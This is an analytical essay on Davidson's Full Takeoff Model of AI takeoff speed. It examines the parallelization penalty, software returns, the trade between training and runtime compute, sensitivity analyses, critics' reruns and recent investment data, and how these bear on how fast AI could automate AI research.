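The heavier penalty makes fast copies less useful if *r* stays at 1.25, but more useful if *r* is adjusted to match past progress. In that case, people would have achieved the known rate of progress with very little effective research, so an AI workforce that escaped the penalty could achieve far more. The 60-fold figure is too high to take literally, since experiments take time and software has limits. But it shows that Kannegieter's evidence could support a faster final stage of takeoff as well as a slower start.

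Even when returns to research are refitted, a heavy penalty for adding researchers can lengthen takeoff if most of AI's help comes from extra copies. At worst, the penalty would nearly cancel AI's contribution to research. Davidson's run without automation roughly approximates that limit, with takeoff lasting 12 years instead of five.

### When software progress accelerates by itself

Suppose that AI does all software research and the stock of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on two effects. Each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies effective research by 2^λ. The next doubling of software is also harder to achieve and takes 2^(1 − φ) times as much effective research. So the time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of:

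2^((1 − φ) − λ)

Each doubling comes faster than the last only if λ is greater than 1 − φ. Since *r* is 1/(1 − φ), this is the same as λ × *r* > 1. Economists call the result hyperbolic growth. Under the equation, software would become infinitely good within a finite time, though real software would run into limits first.

With the FTM's defaults, λ is 0.7 and 1 − φ is 0.8, so the software feedback loop is slightly too weak to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. If that is right, the FTM's default settings don't support Davidson's view that software progress would probably speed itself up after AGI, unless better software also makes each AI researcher more capable.

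But Davidson's measure of the returns may already include the penalty. He compared growth in software with growth in research spending, and his hand calculation multiplies 25% growth in research labour by 1.25 to get 31% growth in software, with no discount for crowding. On that reading, the product of λ and *r* is 1.25, which is above the threshold, and each doubling takes about 9% less time than the one before. The FTM would then apply the penalty twice, unless the program corrects for it. The two readings differ little numerically, but the loop speeds up on this one and slows down on the other.

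The effect of changing λ depends on whether *r* changes too. If *r* stays at 1.25 and λ falls to 0.1, each doubling takes 62% longer than the last, and the feedback loop soon stops mattering. This is probably why Alexander could remove the acceleration by setting λ close to zero. If the user refits *r*, the product of λ and *r* stays on the same side of 1, so λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

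One reader reduced the software loop to a short equation, I′ = cI + f(I)I², where I is AI's ability, c represents progress due to people, and f(I) rises as AI does more of the research. In this equation, growth shifts gradually from exponential to hyperbolic. But the I² term is correct only if λ and φ are both 1, meaning that researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find. With the FTM's defaults, the exponent on I would be 0.9 instead of 2, and growth would not be hyperbolic.

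Forethought's model also includes the need for experiments, which makes the condition stricter. If thinking accounts for a share α of the research input, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective research by only 2^(λα). Progress accelerates only if λα is greater than 1 − φ. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and 1 − φ = 0.25. With these values, λα is 0.3, which narrowly meets the condition, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

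### Estimates of software returns

Recent work estimates the whole ratio, with the penalty included, and compares it with 1. *Estimating Idea Production* looked at five kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program, where the estimate was 0.825. That is below the threshold, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out a value above 1. For the others, the survey gives ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value:

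| Kind of software | Range for returns |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning with limited resources | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the SAT solvers have returns clearly above 1, and they are not AI in the sense that matters here. The survey also warns against dividing software growth by research growth, which is how Davidson got his estimate of 1.25. For chess, this shortcut probably greatly overstates the returns.

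Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for feedback to overcome diminishing returns, so they don't settle the question. The paper treats an explosion as plausible if the estimates are taken at face value, but stresses that the data on both research effort and software progress are very poor.

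Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment in Forethought's model | Returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
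| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. Small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With 1.7 and the other adjustments unchanged, the final value is almost exactly 1. If better algorithms made AI cheaper but no more capable, it would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. That is a weak reason to expect acceleration, because the same evidence could support a middle value below 1.

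Estimates based on human researchers may also understate the returns to adding AI researchers. As a field grows, people have to learn more before they can contribute to it, which economists call the burden of knowledge. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* presents evidence that this burden is increasing in AI research, and suggests that it would not hold back an AGI, which could absorb existing knowledge almost instantly. If so, some of the fall in human research productivity would disappear when AI took over the research, though how much is unknown.

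Forethought's simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. The simulations begin when AI can do all AI research, so they test Davidson's forecast of superintelligence soon after AGI more directly than his forecast of a three-year takeoff. A variant in which AI's contribution grows gradually gives similar results.

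Most of that compression comes from an initial jump in the speed of software progress and does not require the loop to run away. The jump ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold in the simulations, with a middle value of 8. The same research formula gives a 6.5-fold boost at λ = 0.1, well within this range. Kannegieter's penalty would therefore change this forecast much less than it changes the arrival date in the FTM, provided that AI researchers can think far faster than people. If they were more numerous but no faster than people, having 30 times as many would produce an initial jump of about 1.2-fold at λ = 0.1.

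Davidson now sets λ at 0.6, a slightly heavier penalty than the 0.7 he used in 2023, but the change does not reflect new evidence. He and Houlden write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about λ, and they refer readers to the notes on the FTM's website, where Kannegieter found Besiroglu's much lower estimates.

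## Dispute over compute for training and compute for running copies

Crowding among AI researchers matters only if developers can run many of them at once, which depends on runtime compute, the computing power available for running trained systems. Davidson expects developers to have so much runtime compute by the time of AGI that they could use the surplus to make up for a smaller training run. The dispute is about how far extra runtime compute can make up for less training, and for which kinds of work.

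### How many copies could run

The FTM tracks runtime compute because it counts a task as automated only when enough AI copies can run to replace everyone who does it. The number of copies needed rises as automation proceeds. If AI takes over email and people spend the time they save on coding, automating coding takes more copies than before.

The model in the *Takeoff speeds report* starts with 1.6 million people in software research in 2022, which Davidson considers 10 to 100 times too many. He gives an AI researcher a 60-fold advantage over a person of equal ability because it runs faster, never sleeps and can be a copy of the best one. The inflated headcount makes people harder to replace, but the compute needed to run AIs still rarely limits automation in his simulations.

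After a very large training run, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the model. If a run of 1e36 FLOP lasts four months, or about 1e7 seconds, the chips do 1e29 FLOP per second. Davidson estimates that AGI needs 1e16 FLOP per second to do the work of one person, so the chips could run 1e13, or ten trillion, copies, which is more than a thousand for every person alive. The longer report uses 1e17 FLOP per second, which lowers the count to one trillion.

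The same calculation gives very different answers for lower training requirements:

| FLOP needed to train AGI | Copies at 1e16 FLOP per second | Copies at 1e17 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 (Davidson's best guess) | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 1e32 (the later refit) | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 3e29 (Kokotajlo) | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Davidson thinks that if AGI takes less than about 1e28 FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. A hundred thousand AGIs would outnumber the 20,000 good researchers in his worked example, but they could not replace the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Takeoff would then continue after AGI until more chips or better algorithms made it possible to run enough copies.

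The table understates the supply in some respects. It counts only the chips in the largest training run, and if AGI needed as little as 1e28 FLOP, that run would probably still use a small share of the world's chips when AGI arrived. It also assumes that every copy uses as much compute as the hardest task requires, although many tasks may need far less.

In other respects the table may overstate the number of copies. Its figures hold only if the developer can move chips freely from training AI to running it, and if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both. Effective compute applies algorithmic progress since 2020 equally to training and running, but Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a new algorithm might reduce the compute needed for one and not the other. If algorithms became a thousand times as efficient at training and no better at running, ten trillion copies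 would fall to ten billion, which is still plenty. With a requirement of 1e32 FLOP, however, one billion would fall to one million.

Davidson's finding that runtime compute rarely limits takeoff depends heavily on how hard AGI is to train. If training takes 1e32 FLOP, a billion copies working around the clock would put in about as many hours as the world's workforce, which is barely enough to automate all human work.

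### Thinking longer instead of training more

Davidson's best guess implies a large surplus of compute. Only tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI, and trillions of copies could not all usefully join them. Davidson suggests that developers would use some of the surplus to let each system think for longer, for example by writing many answers to a question, evaluating them and submitting the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to each maths problem and choosing among them improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

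The training compute this saves depends on how much data the larger model would have used. If both models train on the same data, the larger one takes about 30 times as much compute, or 1.5 OOMs. If the data grows in proportion to the model, it takes about 900 times as much, or 3 OOMs. Each solution comes from a model 30 times smaller, so generating a hundred of them takes only about three times as much compute as generating one with the larger model, plus the compute needed to evaluate them.

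Davidson guesses that letting a system think longer could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. In one of his examples, a laboratory does a training run of 1e34 FLOP instead of 1e36. The same chips could run 100 billion copies of a fully trained AGI. Running the weaker system with extra thinking time, they produce the output of one billion AGIs. The laboratory thus gives up 2 OOMs of runtime compute to save 2 OOMs of training compute.

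In another of his examples, the exchange rate is worse, and each OOM cut from training requires 2 OOMs more thinking time. The difference matters most at the top of his range, where a run of 1e33 FLOP leaves enough chips for ten billion copies of AGI. Making up the missing 3 OOMs of training with extra thinking time would reduce their output to that of ten million AGIs at the better rate, but only 10,000 at the worse one. So a saving of 3 OOMs helps research only if the exchange rate is good.

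A heavier parallelization penalty (a lower λ) makes it more attractive to move compute from running copies to training. Cutting the number of AI researchers from 100 billion to one billion reduces effective research about 25-fold if λ is 0.7, but only 1.6-fold if λ is 0.1, because most of the extra copies were adding almost nothing.

In Davidson's hand calculation, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year, so the trade's saving of 1 to 3 OOMs brings full automation forward by two to six years. In the FTM, the trade brings his best-guess arrival date forward by about five years, which is in the upper part of that range. At the twelvefold annual growth in the later refit, the same saving brings full automation forward by only one to three years.

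The trade could also reverse the order of events, in which AGI comes first and the arrival date follows once there are enough chips to run it. AI could instead automate every task before anybody has trained a system that can do them all with an ordinary amount of compute to run it. Davidson forecasts superintelligence within a year of the later event, so the trade could lengthen the interval between the arrival date and superintelligence.

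### Whether the gain runs out

Davidson had disabled the trade between training compute and compute for running copies in the version of the FTM that the external reviewer saw. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer rates this as a high-severity problem and asks him to enable the trade with reasonable settings. The results were very sensitive to it, and the reviewer thought there was a strong case that developers would make the trade. The published best guesses allow it.

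The reviewer was more cautious about how far compute for training and compute for running copies can be traded for each other. Davidson's draft said that experiments supported trading at least a few orders of magnitude (OOMs), but no more without further tricks, while the theoretical argument seemed to support trading almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict, because they had built a theoretical model in which the trade stops at about 3 OOMs. That is the top of Davidson's main range, so the model doesn't support his "possibly more".

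The gain from more attempts might run out. If a system solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred, and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about 700,000 for an even chance. If it lacks an idea that the solution requires, more attempts do not help.

Real sets of problems contain a mixture of these cases. *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes experiments by Brown and colleagues in which the chance of at least one correct answer rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore added about as much as going from 10 to 100, but used ten times as much compute. This does not rule out a steady exchange rate, since Davidson also measures the benefits of training in OOMs. But the chance cannot rise past 100%, and the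 trend does not apply to problems that the system never solves. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so in practice something still has to identify the correct answer.

The exchange rate between training and thinking may also change with the size of the system. The reviewer makes a similar point about algorithms, citing a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol in which the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older neural network design, grew with training compute. The reviewer calculates that the advantage measured at 1e24 FLOP would be about 150 times too low at 1e36 FLOP, so better algorithms would be worth more at large scale than the FTM allows. Nothing comparable is known about the trade between training and thinking. OpenAI's result with 100 solutions comes from models far smaller than AGI is likely to be, and the rate could be better or worse for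 a system trained with 1e34 FLOP.

### Jobs where thinking longer helps less

Choosing the best of 100 answers suits work that is easy to check, as does the training of reasoning models. A diplomat cannot hold the same negotiation 100 times and keep the best result, although an AI might rehearse it. Letting an AI think longer is also a poor substitute for missing data, such as medical records it cannot access.

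This weakens the estimate for full automation more than the one for research. The saving that matters at the end of takeoff is on the tasks where longer thinking helps least, but OpenAI's result comes from work that is unusually easy to check.

How thinking longer affects takeoff length depends on how much training compute it saves at the 20% mark compared with the 100% mark. If it saves 2 OOMs at the 20% mark but only 1 at the 100% mark, a gap of 4 OOMs becomes 5, and takeoff lasts a little over a year longer. If it saves 1 OOM at the 20% mark and 3 at the 100% mark, the gap shrinks to 2. If the saving is the same throughout, both dates come sooner and takeoff lasts about as long as before.

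Developers would have much more spare compute near the end of takeoff, which is a reason to expect that extra runtime compute could then replace more training compute. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, tasks at the 20% mark need about 1e15 FLOP per second, a hundred times less than AGI. The chips from a training run of 1e32 FLOP could therefore do the work of ten billion people on those tasks, about 14 times as many as it would take to replace a fifth of the world's workers. The chips from a run of 1e36 FLOP could run one trillion AGIs, nearly 300 times the whole workforce. However, extra thinking might help least on the tasks that remain by then. Davidson ranks the limit on trading runtime compute for training compute seventh among the inputs that most affect takeoff length.

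### Who would pay for the extra thinking

Thinking for longer also has to be profitable. When Davidson wrote, renting a chip that did 1e14 FLOP per second cost about $1 an hour. An AGI that needed 1e16 FLOP per second would have cost $100 an hour, and giving it 100 times as much compute for thinking would have raised that to $10,000 an hour, which very few jobs are worth.

By the time of AGI, though, computation should be far cheaper. If a training run of 1e34 effective FLOP costs $1 trillion, then at the same price per FLOP, an hour of work by an AGI that needs 1e16 FLOP per second costs less than a cent. With 100 times as much thinking, it costs 36 cents, which employers would hardly notice. But suppose training AGI takes only 1e32 FLOP, and a developer tries to build it with a $10 billion run of 1e30. The same extra thinking then costs $36 an hour, or $360 if AGI needs 1e17 FLOP per second,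 which is more than most people earn.

The objection that firms will not buy expensive thinking is weak if AGI is as hard to train as Davidson guessed, but strong if it is much easier. He partly allows for this in a note to the *Takeoff speeds report*. The first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and demand might push up chip prices. In that case, he says, it is more meaningful to ask when automating a task becomes profitable than when AI first becomes able to do it.

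Developers can also make the trade in the opposite direction. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes several techniques for shifting compute between training and inference, which means running a trained model. Asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers but uses more compute for each one. Pruning, which removes some of the connections in a neural network, reduces the compute needed for each answer but usually makes the answers somewhat worse.

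The better choice depends on how much work the system will do. If it will answer billions of routine questions, a developer can spend more on training to make each answer cheaper. If a laboratory wants the equivalent of a few thousand excellent researchers, it can spend less on training and more on long thinking. Even $360 an hour might be a good price for a first-rate AI researcher, so developers are likely to make this trade for AI research before anybody uses it to replace office workers. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that this could allow AI to do all of software research much earlier. That would shorten takeoff if it happened around the 20% mark, because it would speed up the remaining research, but it would mainly bring the whole takeoff forward if it happened well before then.

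### What reasoning models add

Davidson's evidence predates the reasoning models that developers began to sell in 2024. The commercial success of these models supports his view that developers would exploit the trade-off between compute for training and compute for running copies.

Reasoning models are weaker evidence about how much training compute can be saved by using more compute to run a model. They get extra training as well as more time to think, so comparing one with the model it was built from doesn't separate the effects of the two. A proper measurement would hold the training method fixed, vary how long one model thinks, and find how much larger a training run would have to be to bring the same gain. Researchers would then have to repeat this for many kinds of paid work, including work whose results are hard to check.

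In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer already suspects that step-by-step reasoning does more than save compute. The reviewer compares it to a person deliberating slowly rather than relying on quick intuition, and says that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency cannot capture the difference. The reviewer also thinks that chips might benefit more than brains from trading training compute for running compute, because chips carry out successive steps much faster. If deliberation does something that no amount of training can teach a system to do at once, there is no fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. The right number of orders of magnitude would be small for some tasks and unlimited for others.

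For work with checkable answers, a saving of 1 to 3 OOMs is a reasonable estimate. OpenAI's maths result corresponds to a saving of 1.5 to 3 OOMs, and the reviewer's theoretical limit is about 3. Neither figure is very informative about the last tasks that AI learns to do, where I think a saving of 1 OOM or less is more likely than one of 3.

Forecasters who use reasoning models to judge how close AGI is would count part of the saving in training compute twice if they also turned on the FTM's tradeoff between training and runtime compute. Those models already use a lot of compute at runtime, so a training requirement based on what they can do already includes that part.

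## How far the three-year estimate depends on disputed inputs

To find out which inputs matter most to takeoff length, Davidson moved one at a time from its conservative value to its aggressive value and left the others alone. From this test, Davidson ranks them in the following order:

1. AGI training requirement
2. Effective FLOP gap
3. Parallelization penalty, λ
4. Software returns
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
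6. Substitution parameter in research, ρ
7. The limit on trading training compute for runtime compute

The four disputes cover five of these seven inputs. Forecasters also disagree widely about the training requirement, but the ease of automating AI research has drawn much less criticism.

Davidson's summary ranks the inputs by their effect on the estimate but doesn't give the size of each effect in years. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls the test "a superficial sensitivity analysis". If Davidson felt sure about an input and so gave it a narrow range, it will rank low even if his value is wrong.

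The effect of changing an input also depends on the values of the others, as the different results of Kannegieter's cut in λ show. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore thought that varying one input at a time could be misleading.

### What the 10,000 runs leave out

The random runs vary all the inputs at once, which removes part of this problem. For most inputs, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the range for the gap were 1 to 8 OOMs, with a best guess of 4, a quarter of the draws would be below 2.5 OOMs and a quarter above 6, before any redrawing.

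To estimate the AGI training requirement, Davidson took the Bio Anchors distribution, raised it by one order of magnitude, and assigned a 4% chance, down from 10%, that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

All 10,000 runs draw each input from within Davidson's range for it. Kannegieter's λ of 0.1 is a seventh of the default, and the code critic's ρ of −1.25 is two and a half times as negative as Davidson's. If either value lies beyond Davidson's conservative one, none of the runs includes it. The published spread therefore shows how uncertain takeoff length is if Davidson's ranges are right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a range is in the wrong place, as Kannegieter believes the one for λ is.

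Widening the range for λ would only partly meet his objection. Half the draws would still fall below 0.7 and half above it, so the typical run would still use about 0.7. Someone who thinks λ is probably 0.2 would need to lower the best guess.

### Making AGI easier to train

Davidson published one rerun of the model, in which he lowered the median AGI training requirement from about 1e36 FLOP to about 1e31 and did 10,000 new runs.

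| Result | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff length, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff length, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff length, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Takeoff length for AI research tasks, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Arrival date, 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
| Arrival date, median | 2043 | 2034 |
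| Arrival date, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Cutting the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000 moves the median arrival date almost ten years earlier but shortens the median takeoff by only 14 months. Takeoff shortens because a low training requirement rules out wide gaps and leaves developers more room to buy more chips once takeoff starts.

Later forecasters have mostly moved towards the second column. The refit that used newer data put the compute requirement at about 1e32 FLOP and full automation at around 2030. The correction to the most important input since 2023 therefore shortens takeoff. Most of the critics' other changes would have to outweigh this effect for takeoff to last longer than three years.

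New runs would also need a new rule for rejecting draws. The program rejects any draw in which AI can already automate more than 5% of AI research, but the refit's estimate of 1 to 10% suggests that AI may already exceed that limit. Raising the limit would admit draws with wider gaps and longer takeoffs. Larger training runs have the opposite effect, because they leave less room for a wide gap.

### Which baseline a change starts from

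Critics and defenders often quote different starting figures for the same model:

| Baseline | Takeoff length | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess inputs, Davidson's summary | About 5 years | 2044 |
| Best-guess inputs, as critics describe the website's results | About 3.5 years | 2040 |
| 10,000 runs, Davidson's summary | 2.9 years | 2043 |
| 10,000 runs, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | 3.6 years | 2045 |

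The first and third rows differ because of the random draws, and the third and fourth rows come from different versions of the model.

The four-year gap between the 2044 and 2040 dates may come from the runtime trade, which brings Davidson's best-guess arrival date forward by about five years. The website allows the trade by default. If he calculated the 2044 date without it, the two dates agree to within a year once the trade is included in both.

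The apparent effect of a critic's change depends on the baseline. For example, takeoff lasted about 8.6 years when the code critic widened the gap to 7 OOMs. Each extra OOM added 1.2 years if the baseline is Davidson's five years, or 1.7 years if it is 3.5 years. The 3.5-year baseline is probably fairer because the critic used the website's version.

### What the critics' changes did

The next table lists the changes that critics and other readers made to the model and how those changes affected each output. "Not stated" means that the person who made the change did not report its effect on that output.

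| Change | Takeoff length | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Kannegieter: λ from 0.7 to 0.1 | Not stated in the headline result | 2040 to 2045 |
| Kokotajlo: the same change, aggressive settings | Not stated | 2 years later |
| Kokotajlo: the same change, his own settings | Not stated | 3 years later |
| Kokotajlo: requirement 3e29, software returns 2.5, gap 2 OOMs | Not stated | Progress runs away in mid-2028 |
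| Alexander: λ near zero, or very tight bottlenecks | Not stated; the sharp acceleration disappears | Not stated |
| Code critic: requirement 1e39, gap 7 OOMs | About 8.6 years | Not stated; wake-up 2.4 years earlier |
| The same, with the critic's task curve | 11 years | Not stated; wake-up unchanged |
| Code critic: requirement near 1e32, gap near zero | Just over nine months | A little over a year earlier |
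| The same, with the critic's task curve | About 0.1 years longer | 3.4 years earlier |
| Code critic: Kokotajlo's settings, with requirement 1e33 and gap 5 OOMs | Not stated | Not stated; wake-up earlier |
| Code critic: range from 1% to 20% of tasks as wide as the gap | Not stated | A little over two years earlier |
| Code critic: gap 7 OOMs, ρ −1.25, no runtime trade | Longer, size not stated | Later, size not stated |

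Only four rows give a takeoff length, and in all four the critic changed the gap. The lengths range from about nine months to 11 years, almost exactly the spread between Davidson's own 10th and 90th percentiles. These runs do not show that his distribution is too narrow, but the sample is small, and the run that combines the most obstacles has no reported takeoff length.

Kannegieter estimates a five-year delay in arrival, which could lengthen takeoff by at most five years, because a heavier penalty cannot bring the 20% mark forward. On the critics' baseline of 3.5 years, takeoff would then last at most about 8.5 years. If most of the delay comes before the 20% mark, takeoff stays close to 3.5 years.

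Without automation, Davidson's model takes 12 years to cross a 4-OOM gap at the pace of human research he assumed. Under those assumptions, changing the disputed values of λ and ρ, even together, can add at most about seven years to his five-year result.

A wider gap would lengthen takeoff further. If 4 OOMs take 12 years without help from AI, 7 OOMs would take roughly 21 at the same average speed. Within the model, a two-decade takeoff requires both a very wide gap and AI that barely speeds up research. Accepting only one of these implies a takeoff nearer to ten years.

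These limits assume that human investment grows as Davidson guessed, and three years of data are now available to check that guess.

### Investment since 2022

Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year just after wake-up. Epoch had already estimated growth of about one order of magnitude a year over roughly the past decade, and those estimates were available when people first discussed the model.

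| Source of growth, in OOMs a year | Davidson, just after wake-up | Epoch's estimates, past decade |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on the largest run | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| More FLOP per dollar | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Better software | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Total | About 0.65 | About 1 |

Davidson's figures for spending and hardware are close to the record, and most of the difference is in software. He knew that his software assumption was cautious, and he says a more aggressive figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

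If physical compute in the largest training run had kept growing by 0.6 OOMs a year from 3e24 FLOP in 2022, it would be about 8e26 in 2026. Including better algorithms, effective compute would be between 3e28 and 6e28, compared with about 1e26 at the original model's growth rate. These figures extrapolate a trend and do not describe any particular system, but uncertainty in the trend is too small to explain the difference.

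At the recent pace of one OOM a year, developers would cross a 4-OOM gap in four years even without help from AI. Davidson needed automation to shorten the crossing from 12 years to five. The disputes over λ and ρ therefore matter less to a forecast of a few years than they did in 2023, as long as this pace lasts.

Half of that pace comes from spending, which cannot triple every year for long. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total is about 0.7% of a world output of $100 trillion. Tripling that spending three times would bring it to nearly a fifth of world output.

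A developer can still enlarge its biggest run faster than total spending grows by giving it a larger share of the chips, until that share also reaches its limit. If spending on the largest run stopped growing when takeoff began, hardware and software progress alone would add about half an OOM a year, and crossing a 4-OOM gap would take eight years without help from AI. Whether takeoff lasts three years or eight would then depend again on the disputed values of λ and ρ.

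### Whether wake-up has happened

In the FTM, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years after wake-up. If the four companies kept increasing their capital spending at the planned rate, it would double in about 15 months. The comparison is loose, since their capital spending also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and some of the increase may go to more expensive chips rather than more chips. Even so, investors are behaving as they do in the model after wake-up.

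The model ties that behaviour to AI that could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and it is much less clear that AI has reached this level. Davidson's best-guess run put wake-up at about 2034, so if spending is a good sign of wake-up, investors noticed years earlier than that run predicted. He allows for this in a note, saying that investment might rise because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. He did not model either process, though demonstrations can persuade investors long before AI does 6% of the world's cognitive work.

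Epoch AI later built GATE, a model in which investors act on the returns they expect. Epoch AI reports that investment in compute in GATE comes before AI produces much value and may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer thinks GATE handles the reinvestment of AI earnings in chip factories better than Davidson's model does, but that it in effect ignores AI of superhuman speed or quality.

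An early wake-up brings the arrival date forward but could lengthen takeoff. In Davidson's hand calculation, a developer crosses one of the 4 OOMs by giving the largest run a growing share of the world's chips. If developers finish raising that share before AI reaches the 20% mark, they must cross all four OOMs at the slower rate of 0.4 a year, and takeoff lasts ten years instead of eight. An early rise in hardware research spending would have the opposite effect, because the spending improves chips over many years and so would speed up hardware progress during takeoff. The model's users can test the combined effect by lowering the wake-up threshold, but the change in arrival date is easier to predict than the change in takeoff length.

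### Whether anyone could recognise the 20% mark

We can check a forecast of takeoff length only if we can tell when takeoff starts. Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that most of the quantities he uses are not straightforward to measure, "at least not today".

To apply his definition, a researcher would have to divide every job into its smallest subtasks, add up what people earned from each one in 2020, and judge whether AI could readily take it over. That judgement depends partly on how fast organisations could adapt, and most organisations have not tried to find out.

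In 2023 Davidson took estimates of the AI market, between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because he reckoned that automating 1% would add about $500 billion a year to world output. But revenue measures what customers have already bought, while the definition concerns what AI could do. Competition can also lower the price of automated work, so AI might take over a large share of tasks and bring in little revenue.

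Davidson was inferring a figure below 1% at about the time Alexander suspected that the same AI systems might already be able to do 20% of jobs. They probably disagree partly about how much reorganisation the word "readily" allows, which revenue figures cannot settle.

The longer report also measures takeoff by economic growth, which is easier to observe, as the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth has not averaged more than 5% over any five years since 1974, so statisticians would notice the start. Another measure, which Davidson took from Christiano, compares the lengths of successive doublings of world output. Since 1913, no doubling has been twice as fast as the one before it. Davidson expects a couple of doublings to be three or four times as fast during the transition to advanced AI, and gives more than a 20% chance to one that is over eight times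 as fast.

These measures record AI's impact, which may lag far behind what AI could do. If firms are slow to adopt AI, growth could stay below 5% while AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them.

People tracking takeoff will have to estimate the 20% mark from the size of training runs or from tests of particular skills. At the later refit's twelvefold annual growth, a tenfold error in the compute needed for that mark moves the start of takeoff by about 11 months, nearly a third of the median length.
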